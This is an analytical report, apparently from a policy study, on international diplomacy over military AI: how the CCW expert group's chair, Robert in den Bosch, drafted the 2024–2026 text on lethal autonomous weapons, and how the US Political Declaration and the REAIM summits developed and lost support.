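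It also helps a chair if their own government shows some restraint. Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg joined Brazil's 2025 call to move towards negotiations, but the Netherlands did not. The Dutch government may have had other reasons, but signing would have made it harder for in den Bosch to present himself as neutral to the states that opposed moving towards negotiations.

The two roles can also support each other. UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* (2025) describes an event the Netherlands hosted in New York so that the chair, in den Bosch, could explain the GGE's work to diplomats at the General Assembly. Singapore offered to sponsor the resolution endorsing the cyber group's report. In both cases the country used its resources to support the process without promoting its own position on the disputed points.

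### Why states give a chair power

Governments guard their control over negotiations, but they still let one diplomat write the text. Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, attributes this to three problems that states cannot easily solve among themselves.

The first problem is an agenda that is too crowded or keeps shifting. A chair can put topics in order and replace dozens of proposals with a single text, which Tallberg calls agenda management.

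Governments hide the least they would accept, because others would push them down to it, but a chair who hears it in confidence can broker a deal. Suppose one government publicly rejects any time limit on an autonomous weapon's operation and another demands a strict one, but both could live with a loose limit. If each hears only the other's public position, the talks fail. If both confide in the chair, the chair can draft the loose limit without revealing who gave way.

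Representation is needed because a large group cannot speak to outsiders all at once. In den Bosch's briefings in New York are an example.

These tasks give the chair private information and control over procedure, and Tallberg expects chairs to use both for their own country's benefit as well as the group's. States can guard against national bias by electing someone whose government has moderate or weak views on the subject, by limiting the chair's term, or by appointing co-chairs who watch each other. A consensus rule also restrains the chair, because it leaves only texts that every party can accept.

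The article is purely theoretical. Tallberg tested the argument in a book, mainly on the European Union, and Tallberg (2009) reports firm support there, with governments holding the EU presidency making negotiations more efficient and shifting the results in their own favor. These findings may not apply elsewhere, because the EU presidency rotates, so every member expects a turn, and many regard the EU as unique. Tallberg also offers a rival explanation, in which chairs behave impartially because everyone expects them to and have influence because others see them as legitimate. An impartial chair and a self-interested one who fears a veto may behave in much the same way, so it is hard to tell from the GGE which explanation is right.

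Studies of UN negotiations add other conditions. Blavoukos and Bourantonis found that a chair's influence depends on the mandate, the decision rule and political backing. Walker and Biedenkopf criticise earlier theories for assuming that every chair could act as a broker. They point out that a chair formally has only procedural powers, but delegations let the chair do more if they trust the chair to be competent, fair and well disposed towards them.

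The evidence comes from 31 interviews and from documents on the Copenhagen and Paris climate conferences, which worked under the same consensus rule. In Copenhagen, delegations refused even to look at the Danish chair's compromise text. In Paris, they chose to work from a French text full of proposed compromises, although a safer compilation was available. The French then steered the agreement towards the most ambitious version that all parties could accept, so a trusted chair can affect the substance even under consensus. The comparison is persuasive about how trust works, but less persuasive about how much difference it made, because China and the United States had drawn closer before Paris, renewable energy had become much cheaper, and the interviewees knew which conference had succeeded.

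The least ambitious parties seem to have limited what the GGE could agree in 2026, which fits Tallberg's point about consensus better than it fits the Paris case. The chair, In den Bosch, had plenty of goodwill, and Belgium said few chairs could have brought the group so far. But Austria found the outcome "quite below our expectations", while Russia welcomed it and still saw no need for new restrictions.

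### One chair or two

With two co-chairs, two regions or political camps can each have someone they trust leading the group, and the co-chairs can divide the consultations. However, they have to agree before they can propose anything, and delegations may hear different things from each of them. If they come from opposing camps, they have to negotiate every draft with each other first.

Having a single chair does not determine whether the GGE reaches agreement. The group failed to agree on conclusions in 2021, when Marc Pecsteen of Belgium was chair, but succeeded in 2026, when in den Bosch was chair and had the advantage of the three-year mandate.

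The UN's cyber group is the stronger case for a single chair. After about five years, Gafoor knew the history of every compromise, and he could refuse all further amendments on the last day without persuading a co-chair. The drawback was a weaker report. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* calls it watered down and notes that it put off a proposed UN fund and a fellowship programme to help poorer countries. The Arab Group also complained that the chair had removed a planned working group on international law. Two co-chairs might have protected more of these demands, or they might have failed to agree on them before the session ended.

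The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance was held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its two co-chairs were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia (United Nations, 2026), which paired a developing country in Latin America with a member of the European Union. According to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*, military uses of AI fell outside the Dialogue's mandate, so it is useful here only as an example of shared leadership.

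The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance had more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. López and Tammsaar shared the work by inviting governments and other participants to co-chair the discussions on individual themes, as Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reports. The Dialogue produced a co-chairs' summary, which needed the agreement of the two co-chairs but not of the 163 delegations. It therefore shows that co-chairs can run a broad discussion, but it is little evidence of whether they could bring a contested text to consensus.

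In October 2015 the two co-chairs of the body preparing the Paris climate conference released a shortened draft. Developing countries criticised it and put their proposals back in, and it ended up with more brackets than before. The breakthrough came after the co-chairs handed the text to the French presidency. Trust probably mattered more than the number of chairs, since the Danish presidency of 2009 was a single office and still sent mixed signals. Denmark's climate ministry wanted to work through the UN negotiations while the prime minister's office tried to bypass them, and the official whom developing countries trusted most left two months before the conference.

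A consensus group that has to draft rules is probably safer with one chair and well-chosen friends of the chair. This offers much of the balance of a pair while leaving one person responsible for the text. Co-chairs suit discussions and also practical groups such as those under the Political Declaration, where states act as co-leads. They may also be the only option if two camps would each reject a chair from the other. But each additional post is another appointment to agree on. The meeting that failed to settle the cyber body's agenda in 2026 also failed to appoint its co-facilitators.

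### How chairing goes wrong

A week before the Copenhagen conference, the Danish presidency discussed a compromise text in secret with 20 to 30 countries. *The Guardian* published a leaked version on the second day, and other delegations saw that it favoured the United States. One experienced negotiator told Walker and Biedenkopf that the Danes' later proposal was balanced and realistic, but that by then nobody trusted them. Who wrote the text may therefore have mattered more than what it said. Early signs of this kind of distrust are questions about who wrote a draft and who has seen it. Delegations that ask for their original proposals back have usually lost confidence in the chair's version as well.

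Small meetings can be useful because delegations rarely give up public positions in front of everyone. At the Paris climate talks, all the business of the last two days took place behind closed doors. The French had spent the previous year travelling to meet governments, promised "no surprises" and made themselves available to any delegation that wanted to talk. At the Copenhagen talks, the Danes moved to small meetings before doing this groundwork, and delegations then refused their request for a closed group of friends of the chair. Warning signs for a chair include delegations insisting on doing everything in the full meeting, or the same small delegations repeatedly missing the informal ones.

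Drafts can change substantially at the end of a session. Pakistan's delegate recalled that on the GGE's final night in 2023, at one or two in the morning, somebody asked of each passage whether everyone could live with it. By his account, the group deleted almost everything, although some limits on the weapons' use survived. In 2026, according to Austria, a few delegations brought major changes in the last days. A chair can reduce the risk of late changes by sending drafts early and not leaving disputed paragraphs to the final evening. If delegations still say with days to go that their capitals have not cleared the text, there may not be enough time left.

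Finally, a group can end with a summary that no delegation has endorsed, as the GGE did in 2021, when the chair's summary went into an annex. The warning sign appears much earlier, when delegates keep repeating general positions and stop commenting on the wording. In den Bosch said in March that he would "personally see it as a failure" if all he could report was a good discussion.

### The limits in den Bosch described

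The chair told the March session that "progress cannot depend on the Chair alone" and asked delegations to approach each other instead of waiting for him to find every compromise. He added that only one full revision of the text was possible before the final session, so he had to get it as right as he could. In August he told delegations that they were responsible for the result.

The mandate also limited him. He described the task as "nothing less, but also nothing more" than formulating elements by consensus. In a March interview reported in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026), he said states would realistically miss the UN secretary-general's 2026 deadline for a binding treaty, which he again placed outside the remit of the Geneva talks. He could warn governments of the possible consequences of failing to agree, including a breakaway treaty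 negotiated elsewhere, but he could not tell them to start negotiating a treaty in Geneva.

The group also overruled his plan, in March, to leave recommendations out of the report and not to discuss what should happen after the GGE finished in September. Pakistan wanted clear recommendations if the group could agree on them, and Russia had no strong preference. The report that the GGE adopted on 4 September made two recommendations, asking the Review Conference to endorse the elements and to decide by consensus how the group's work should continue.

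## Groups outside the UN: the Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

Outside the UN, a government that wants a common text on military AI can write one and invite others to endorse it. Governments that dislike the text can decline, but they cannot block it. The endorsers can then meet to put the text into practice without renegotiating it with those that declined.

The US-led Political Declaration followed this model closely. The REAIM summits on responsible military AI are looser, because governments can attend without endorsing the final document and people from outside government also take part. Both initiatives started in The Hague in February 2023. By 2026 the United States had suspended its work on the Declaration, while the summits continued with less support.

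### From twelve points to ten measures

The United States presented a first version of the Declaration on the final day of the Hague summit. It had 12 points, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI* (2023). One called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over AI weapons, and another called for humans to keep control of all actions concerning nuclear weapons.

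US officials then revised the text with help from allies. The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, released in November 2023, has ten measures and no longer mentions nuclear weapons or levels of human judgment. The closest wording is that training should enable personnel to make "appropriate context-informed judgments". The revision removed the plainest statements on human control, but the new version had many more supporters. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the new signatories as the most momentous part of the update.

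Thirty-two states had endorsed the Declaration by 1 November 2023, and 54 by late March 2024. They included Germany, Japan, Singapore, Ukraine, Libya, Malawi and San Marino. Breaking Defense's *40-plus countries convening next week to thrash out ‘responsible AI’* (2024) noted that China, India, Iran, North Korea and Russia had not endorsed the Declaration.

The ten measures apply to all military uses of AI, from weapons and intelligence to payroll. In March 2024 the endorsers divided nine of them among three working groups.

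| Measure | What states should do | Working group |
|---|---|---|
| A | Make sure their armed forces adopt and apply the principles | None |
| B | Take steps such as legal reviews to keep use within international law; consider how AI could protect civilians better | Oversight |
| C | Have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems, including weapons | Oversight |
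| D | Minimise unintended bias | Oversight |
| E | Make sure personnel take appropriate care | Accountability |
| F | Use methods, data and documents that their own defence personnel can understand and audit | Accountability |
| G | Train the people who use these systems or approve their use | Accountability |
| H | Give each system explicit, well-defined uses | Assurance |
| I | Test systems rigorously throughout their life | Assurance |
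| J | Build in safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch a system off | Assurance |

### What the Declaration asks of commanders and officials

Measures B, C, G and J deal most directly with human oversight. The fullest guide to them is *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a 2023 commentary by Shawn Steene and Chris Jenks. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped to develop the Declaration, and Jenks advises the US Army on the law of war. They wrote partly to promote the Declaration, but they are frank about its limits.

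**Senior review** (measure C) applies to the development and deployment of a system, not to its use. Steene and Jenks cite as an example a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons which, with some exceptions, requires senior officials to review a weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. These officials approve a type of weapon, not the particular missions on which commanders later use it.

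**Legal review** (measure B) appears only as an example of the "appropriate steps" a state should take. Steene and Jenks mention other possible steps, such as training in the law of war and procedures for reporting violations. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must already review new weapons, so the measure is weaker than their existing obligation, but it also covers AI tools that are not weapons.

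**Training** (measure G) should teach operators, and the commanders who approve a system's use, what the system can and cannot do. This is partly to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendations without thinking. Such training is useful for decision-support software, but the Declaration sets no minimum time for examining a proposed target.

**The ability to disengage a system** (measure J) is the closest the Declaration comes to human supervision with the power to stop a system. States should have safeguards that let them respond to unintended behaviour, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". But a person need not operate the safeguard. Steene and Jenks give the example of automatic self-destruct systems on space rockets, which react faster than a human monitor could. A weapon that shut itself down after a fault might therefore satisfy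 the measure even if no operator could stop it.

No measure in the Political Declaration requires a person to approve each strike or to limit how long and over what area an autonomous weapon may operate. Measure H limits a system to defined uses, but engineers and planners can define those uses years before an operation. Six of the ten measures use the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", which leaves each government to decide what counts as appropriate. Outsiders would find it hard to check that decision, since measure F gives only the state's own defence personnel access to a system's documentation.

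### Three working groups and their leaders

The endorsers held their first plenary on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland. The meeting drew 161 representatives from 60 countries, some of them online, according to *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024), an account by CISSM, the university centre that co-hosted it. Forty-six of the countries had endorsed the Declaration, and 14 came as observers. Delegations included both military officers and civilian officials, and the meeting was closed to the public.

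The State Department planned a yearly cycle in which a different endorsing state would host each plenary, and smaller groups would run workshops, exchanges and wargames in between. The groups would report to the next plenary, which would collect the lessons and set the agenda for the following year. According to a US official quoted by Breaking Defense, the preparations were already useful because each government had to work out which of its agencies dealt with the subject.

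The best public account of the working groups is Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push*, based on interviews with two US officials. Five states were to spend a year gathering other countries' views and experience for a second plenary in 2025:

- The United States and Bahrain co-led the group on **assurance**, which covered well-defined uses, testing and safeguards, including ways to shut a system down. The Pentagon official Madeline Mortelmans said the United States chose these technical subjects because it had a "particular comparative advantage" there.
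- Canada and Portugal co-led the group on **accountability**. They were to look at how armed forces train personnel, document their systems and make sure that people take appropriate care.
- Austria led the group on **oversight**, at first without a partner. Its subjects were legal review, supervision by senior officials and unintended bias.

Despite its name, the "oversight" group covered only part of human oversight. The accountability group covered training, and the assurance group covered the ability to disengage a system. A delegation interested in what an operator must be able to do would have had to follow all three.

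Austria was chosen even though it had called for negotiations in the GGE, while the United States preferred voluntary measures. Austria also sponsors the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons. The Declaration's endorsers promised to support it "without prejudice to ongoing discussions" elsewhere, so a government could work on legal reviews with the Pentagon and still campaign for binding rules in Geneva.

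At the plenary the leaders set out their plans for the year and invited all interested endorsing states to take part. The plans are not public, and it is unclear how the two pairs divided their work or whether Austria ever found a partner.

### What became of the groups

None of the three groups appears to have published a report, guidelines or minutes. One of the few publicly documented follow-up activities is a 72-minute side event at the UN. According to the description in UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, the event would show how endorsers were cooperating through expert exchanges, shared practices and training, but the description lists no product of any group.

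In 2025, the UN secretary-general asked states for their views on military AI. Canada's submission, *Canada's Views on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, discusses accountability, oversight and the danger of relying too much on machines, but does not mention the Declaration or the working group Canada co-led.

The process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, which records only the one plenary. In July 2026 Just Security wrote that the United States "has suspended its efforts". The working groups therefore do not seem to be meeting in 2026. They worked behind closed doors, so some contact between officials may have continued, but there is no public sign of it.

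The suspension fits a wider change in US policy. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", and refers to "any lawful use" as the limit on how the armed forces may use AI. The Declaration's measures on testing, training and senior review were meant to add good practice to what the law already requires. If the US government recognises no limit except the law, it has little reason to promote these measures abroad.

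### The REAIM summits and their documents

Each REAIM summit has produced a non-binding document, and each document has been more specific than the one before.

| Summit | Hosts | Document | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Netherlands and South Korea | Call to Action | More than 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | South Korea, with Singapore | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Yes | No |
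| A Coruña, February 2026 | Spain | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, later 45 | No | No |

The figure for The Hague comes from Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, and other counts are slightly lower. The Hague text committed governments to little beyond respecting international law and using AI responsibly, and human rights experts complained that it did not address dangers such as AI-guided drones.

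The text became more detailed at the Seoul summit. REAIM's Blueprint for Action, *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, states that personnel should be able to "understand, explain, trace and trust" what an AI system produces. It also commits endorsers to further talks on national oversight, testing and training. CKOM, a Canadian radio station, reported 61 endorsers. According to Just Security, China refused to endorse the document mainly because of a passage about keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Just Security also found that the document offered too few ways to carry out its 20 actions.

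Spain wanted the third summit to fill that gap. It could draw on *Responsible by Design*, a September 2025 report from an independent commission set up through the first summit. UNIDIR also advised successive host governments (UNIDIR, 2026). In A Coruña, ministers finalised the document on the second day while other participants held their own sessions. The organisers then announced which states had endorsed it.

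### Human oversight in "Pathways to Action"

*Pathways to Action*, the 2026 REAIM document, invites governments, companies and others to take practical steps. Its position on responsibility is close to the GGE's guiding principles: states and individuals, "rather than machines and algorithms", bear legal and ethical responsibility and remain accountable for what they do and what they fail to do.

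The most useful paragraph is on decision-support software, which "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". The degree of human involvement should depend on the operational context, the system's function and technical characteristics, the risks and benefits, and human factors such as training and fatigue. Fatigue belongs on the list because an officer at the end of a night shift may accept targets they would have questioned when rested, and a rule that only requires "a human" to approve targets would not account for this. But the paragraph does not specify how many proposals one person can properly examine in an hour, or what a commander should do when there are too many.

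Several other recommendations could go fairly directly into a defence ministry's procedures:

- Operators and their superiors should have a structured period of training and familiarisation before they use a system in operations.
- Armed forces should test each system for defined uses and conduct legal reviews of weapons that use AI.
- They should keep audit trails and have a way to report incidents, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.
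- Governments should consider digital forensics and clear procedures for reviews after an operation.
- A ministry could appoint a Chief Responsible AI Officer to coordinate the work and act as a contact for other countries.

States should also share information about their oversight arrangements "where consistent with national security". This could help governments learn from each other, although each decides what it can safely reveal. States are to "ensure" that personnel receive training, but only to "encourage" clear chains of command and "consider" risk assessments before deployment.

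The new document is stronger than the Political Declaration on what happens after a system is used, and it gives more detail on the human role in decisions. It has no equivalent to the Declaration's recommendation that states should be able to disengage or deactivate a system. Neither document mentions nuclear weapons.

*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a paper from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, compares the text with the commission's five core recommendations. The summit took up two, on legal and ethical principles and on national policies for human responsibility. It left out a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. The forum and network would have needed money and staff, which RSIS thinks made governments wary.

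### Why most of the governments present did not sign

On 5 February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at the summit endorsed the document, including Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. A later list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) names 45 states. Some governments may have needed more time to approve the text, so the first figure slightly exaggerates the loss of support, but 45 is still well below the total for Seoul.

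In the Reuters report *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026), delegates said that uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe was one reason some countries hesitated to sign joint agreements. Horowitz and Kahn make a similar point in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. A government unsure of its standing with Washington or Beijing has reason to avoid a statement that either might oppose. The United States and China both sent much smaller delegations than they had sent to the Seoul summit.

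Some of the hesitation was about the text. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. The organisers had made the text more practical because critics found the earlier ones too vague. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear that their adversaries will not accept them.

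The US refusal is easier to explain than China's. The administration had voted against the General Assembly's resolution on military AI a few months earlier and had stopped promoting its own Declaration. China had objected to the nuclear passage at Seoul, but the 2026 text has no such passage, so it must have had another reason. At the 2026 summit, the Chinese delegation spoke of "human-centered" military AI and urged prudence, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. China had recommended working through the UN as early as 2023, and it supported a new UN process in June 2026. It may not want to strengthen a summit series led by US allies, but this is a guess.

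The organisers had postponed the summit from September 2025, which probably weakened support for it. RSIS believes that the summit lost momentum in the meantime. RSIS rejects the explanation that the General Assembly's work on military AI drew support away, because the Netherlands and South Korea, which founded the summits, also sponsored the Assembly's resolutions on the subject.

### Fast, practical and easy to abandon

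Voluntary groups can move quickly. The United States took 13 months to go from a first draft to 54 endorsements and three working groups, whereas the GGE met for almost nine years before it agreed its elements. But the Declaration was easier to agree, because the United States did not have to persuade China, India or Russia, and much of the text followed existing US policy. The measure on bias, for example, adapts one of the Pentagon's ethical principles.

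Such a group can also discuss practice more easily. At the Maryland meeting, Pentagon staff demonstrated an online toolkit for checking AI projects, and South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands explained how they were turning the principles into national policy. Mallory Stewart, the US diplomat in charge of arms control, argued that governments could discuss their difficulties more openly without campaigners or companies in the room. This is plausible, since an officer is unlikely to describe a failed test in public. But because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether the exchanges changed how any armed force uses AI.

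Neither text sets out a procedure for dealing with a state that ignores a measure, though other states can complain. The Declaration's endorsers promised to release "appropriate information" about what they had done, but they set no format, deadline or review. The texts may still have some influence through training manuals, purchasing rules and later negotiations. For example, a defence official who wants money for better testing can point to a promise the government has made.

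The states outside these initiatives include some whose weapons cause the most concern. The REAIM organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. In Geneva in June 2026, Russia called the series "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of imposing ready-made solutions on others. Other states may also dislike having to accept or reject a text they did not write. Bruun and colleagues note that the secretary-general's 2025 report on military AI included the view that initiatives outside the UN could undermine more inclusive efforts. The State Department had argued in 2024 that disagreement over autonomous weapons should not prevent progress elsewhere. That is a reasonable defence of work on testing and training, but a weak defence of rules that depend on adversaries following them too.

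The Declaration's greatest weakness was its dependence on one government. The United States wrote the text, organised the plenary, provided much of the material and co-led the most technical working group. Sharing the leadership of the working groups did not solve this, because no other state had taken on convening the next plenary. Anyone setting up a similar group would do well to settle the next host before the first meeting ends and to publish enough of the work for others to continue it.

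REAIM has coped better with the loss of US support because different countries take turns as host. Even so, it had no announced host to follow Spain for four months, until Kenya said in June 2026 that it would hold the fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027. Just Security suggests this summit could give countries in the global south better access to the companies developing the technology.

Horowitz and Kahn propose that REAIM take over some of the training and exchange of expertise that the Declaration was meant to provide. Three of the five states that led the Declaration's working groups, Austria, Canada and Portugal, have endorsed *Pathways to Action*, so they could bring that experience to REAIM. The summits are more public than the Declaration's meetings, but they already include closed sessions. A small group of officials could also meet between summits and report to the next one,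 if a government were willing to pay for the group and keep convening it.

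## Building a common text: the chair's drafts of 2024 to 2026

The GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, needed a text that no party would block, a constraint that the sponsor of a voluntary declaration does not face. From 2024 to 2026 he kept a single draft in circulation, revised it after each round of comments, and turned it into the group's report only in the final months.

### Merging proposals into a first draft

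States made proposals at the first session of 2024 and in the months after it. The chair, in den Bosch, combined them with the group's earlier conclusions in one draft, which he presented at the second session that year. He later told the parties that working on a text had moved delegations from political positions to legal, military and technical questions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In his 2025 New York briefing, he called the draft his "best guess" at what a set of elements could look like. This modest description probably made it easier for delegations to correct the draft without attacking the chair.

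The draft became known as the rolling text, because in den Bosch planned to update it at every formal session. It had five parts, or "boxes":

1. A working description of lethal autonomous weapons systems
2. The application of IHL
3. Prohibitions and regulations
4. Further measures, such as legal reviews, testing and training
5. Responsibility and accountability

The boxes let the group revise one subject without reopening the others. In March 2025 the chair, Robert in den Bosch, issued new versions of Boxes I and II on one day and Box III on the next, as Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) records. That September he revised Box I mid-session. Delegations discussed his version on the Thursday and turned to wording from the ICRC on the Friday, according to Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

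However, the subjects depend on each other. The description in Box I decides which weapons the prohibitions in Box III cover, so a government may not accept either until it has seen both. By March 2026 the chair was saying that he would have to revise Boxes III and IV together, and his next version had no boxes.

States kept submitting their own material. In 2025, 11 states, including Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, submitted a full set of draft articles. Eleven European states, including the chair's own country, the Netherlands, submitted a paper on the human role in using these weapons. His government had therefore taken a public position on one of the most disputed subjects in his text.

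### Nothing final until everything is final

The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) begins by stating that the group's consensus was only provisional, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

This makes it easier for governments to trade. A state might accept limits on how long a weapon may operate because the description of an autonomous weapon is narrow. If the description later becomes broader, the state can withdraw its agreement. The drawback is that every paragraph remains open to change until the end, so delegations can still propose large changes at the last session. Austria complained that a few did so in 2026.

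Readers outside the talks can also mistake a provisional text for a settled one. In February 2025 the Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, reported that the group had "provisionally found consensus" on a description of these weapons. The report was accurate, but the group later rewrote much of the description.

The chair also had to choose between a clean text and one with square brackets, which mark words that some delegations have not accepted. Brackets show where delegations disagree, but they also let a delegation maintain an objection without explaining it. With a clean text, a delegation that dislikes a phrase has to say so and should preferably propose a replacement.

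In den Bosch used almost no brackets in his text. The December version has one pair, around an opening phrase that limits the description to "the scope of the application of the CCW" and to "the purpose of these elements". By August 2026 he had kept the first limit without brackets and dropped the second. Text without brackets was not necessarily agreed, and Turkey objected to about ten paragraphs on the first morning of the final session.

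### Whom to consult between sessions

The group had only 30 days of formal meetings in three years, so its chair, in den Bosch, did much of the work between sessions. He usually consulted observers separately from the parties. According to Acheson (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, for example, he went through his latest changes with observers online in January 2026. Separate meetings let the parties discuss concessions among themselves, but campaigners and non-party states may not hear why a sentence has changed.

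His friends of the chair in 2025 came from Australia, Brazil, the Philippines and Switzerland. This gave him contacts on different sides of the debate, since Australia had co-sponsored the draft articles with the United States and Brazil spoke for the 42 states that wanted to move towards negotiations.

For the 2025 consultations he also wrote a background paper on human judgement and control and on a weapon's "critical functions", meaning how it identifies, selects and engages targets. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists questions he sent out with it. One was which factors should determine how much human involvement is necessary, and when. The chair can use delegations' answers to such questions to draft text, and delegations can answer without committing themselves to specific wording.

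UNODA and Reaching Critical Will list the successive versions of the text:

| Date | Version | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Revised rolling text, in versions of 8 and 26 November | To give the March 2025 session a single draft |
| 12 May 2025 | Updated rolling text | To take in the March debate and test new wording on the human role |
| 3–5 September 2025 | Revised Box I, further suggestions and the chair's thoughts on critical functions | To try out descriptions of the weapons during the session |
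| 18 December 2025 | Complete rolling text | To prepare a full reading in March 2026 |
| 5 June 2026 | Rolling text without boxes | To present one continuous text for consultations that month |
| 7 July 2026 | Draft final report | To put the elements into the document that the group would adopt |
| 11 August 2026 | Additional suggestions | To explore compromises without replacing the July draft |
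| 31 August 2026 | Revised paragraph 25 | To respond to the first day's debate on the description |
| 3 September 2026 | Revised draft final report | To bring the week's changes together for a paragraph-by-paragraph reading |
| 4 September 2026 | Final report | To submit the agreed elements to the Review Conference |

### A draft report and suggestions beside it

On 7 July 2026 the chair, Robert in den Bosch, placed the June text in a draft final report as subsection A of its conclusions, so delegations were now discussing the document they would have to adopt. He asked for written comments on the procedural parts to save meeting time. Russia argued that a separate subsection with its own title went beyond the mandate, but the chair kept it.

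In August the chair circulated "additional suggestions" on some paragraphs. According to the United Nations transcript, he stressed that these did not revise the draft report and were only meant to help delegations find common ground. If delegations rejected a suggestion, they could keep the July wording. This is a sensible way to test a compromise late in a negotiation, although it gives delegations two texts to study. Nigeria, an observer, warned that the new wording must not disturb compromises in the June text, and Turkey complained that the latest drafting had removed safeguards it wanted.

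The final session began with the paragraph describing the weapons. In den Bosch listened for most of Monday 31 August, put a revised version on the screen in the afternoon and gave delegations 15 minutes to study it. He told them he was not looking for new ideas and wanted to know whether the text stayed within their red lines, even if they were unhappy with it. He then invited them to tell him "what I have done wrong".

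On Tuesday, after the discussion produced several competing versions, he moved the paragraph to an informal meeting that evening. He did the same on Thursday with the paragraphs on the human role. The rest of the report went through a formal reading while delegates negotiated the hardest passages elsewhere. This method leaves no public record of the decisive discussion, so people who were not there may not know why a phrase changed.

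### When to drop a paragraph

The chair, In den Bosch, removed the old paragraph 34 from the revised draft of 3 September. In the December version, the corresponding paragraph said that states "shall refrain from" making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. According to the United Nations transcript, some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. In den Bosch thought "should" would be worse, since it might weaken obligations states already had. He said the subject could return in negotiations on an instrument.

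Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the loss but did not reject the draft. Switzerland called the text a minimum basis and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package. The chair therefore risked losing support by deleting either too little or too much.

He tried other solutions before deleting text. He reworded a disputed reference to international law using language from the CCW's preamble, which every party had already accepted. He split one provision in two because some delegations cared mainly about its opening, while others considered the rest essential. In another paragraph, he kept terms that had no agreed legal meaning and added an explanation.

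That last solution seems to have been dropped. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, which appear to be the terms in question. References to ethical considerations and to design and development were also removed. The organisation called the text "significantly watered down" and blamed certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. It still considered the result a sufficient basis for negotiations.

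Belgium had feared this in March, when it spoke of a "deleting through consensus spree", according to the United Nations transcript. On the first day of the final session, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots urged states not to accept the removal of large parts of the text for the sake of consensus.

On Thursday, In den Bosch answered that the group had 128 parties and the report could not simply combine what each of them wanted. When he presented the result the following week, he said every delegation had made difficult concessions, but that this was "not a loss" because the work would continue.

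This is a fair defence of a chair who had to deliver a consensus text, but it understates how hard it is to restore a deleted paragraph. Supporters have to win consensus for it again, which opponents can block simply by refusing. Still, if the paragraph had stayed, the group could have lost the entire report. Belgium took the practical view that the remaining text was a foundation and "the only way to build from here is up".

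### Paragraph 25: three ways to join a weapon to its parts

Paragraph 25 describes the weapons that the other elements cover. The group called it a "characterization" because "definition" would sound more final. As Pakistan pointed out, the paragraph does not prohibit or permit anything. But the rules that follow apply only to weapons that fit the description, so delegations argued over almost every word.

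| Date | How the parts belong together | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | "an integrated combination" | Its components "enable the system to identify and/or select" |
| December 2025 | "a functionally integrated combination" | It "can identify, select, and engage a target" |
| June 2026 | "functionally integrated technological components" | It "can identify, select, and engage a target" |
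| 31 August 2026 | Components "that operate together" | They do so to identify, select and engage a target "with lethal force" |
| Final | Components "operating together" | It "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |

An autonomous weapon can consist of several separate machines. For example, a radar might find a vehicle, a computer elsewhere might classify it, and a launcher several kilometres away might fire. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation warned that the phrase "integrated combination" could exclude such a system because its parts are not physically joined. The delegation preferred an ICRC proposal that referred to a system including one or more weapons.

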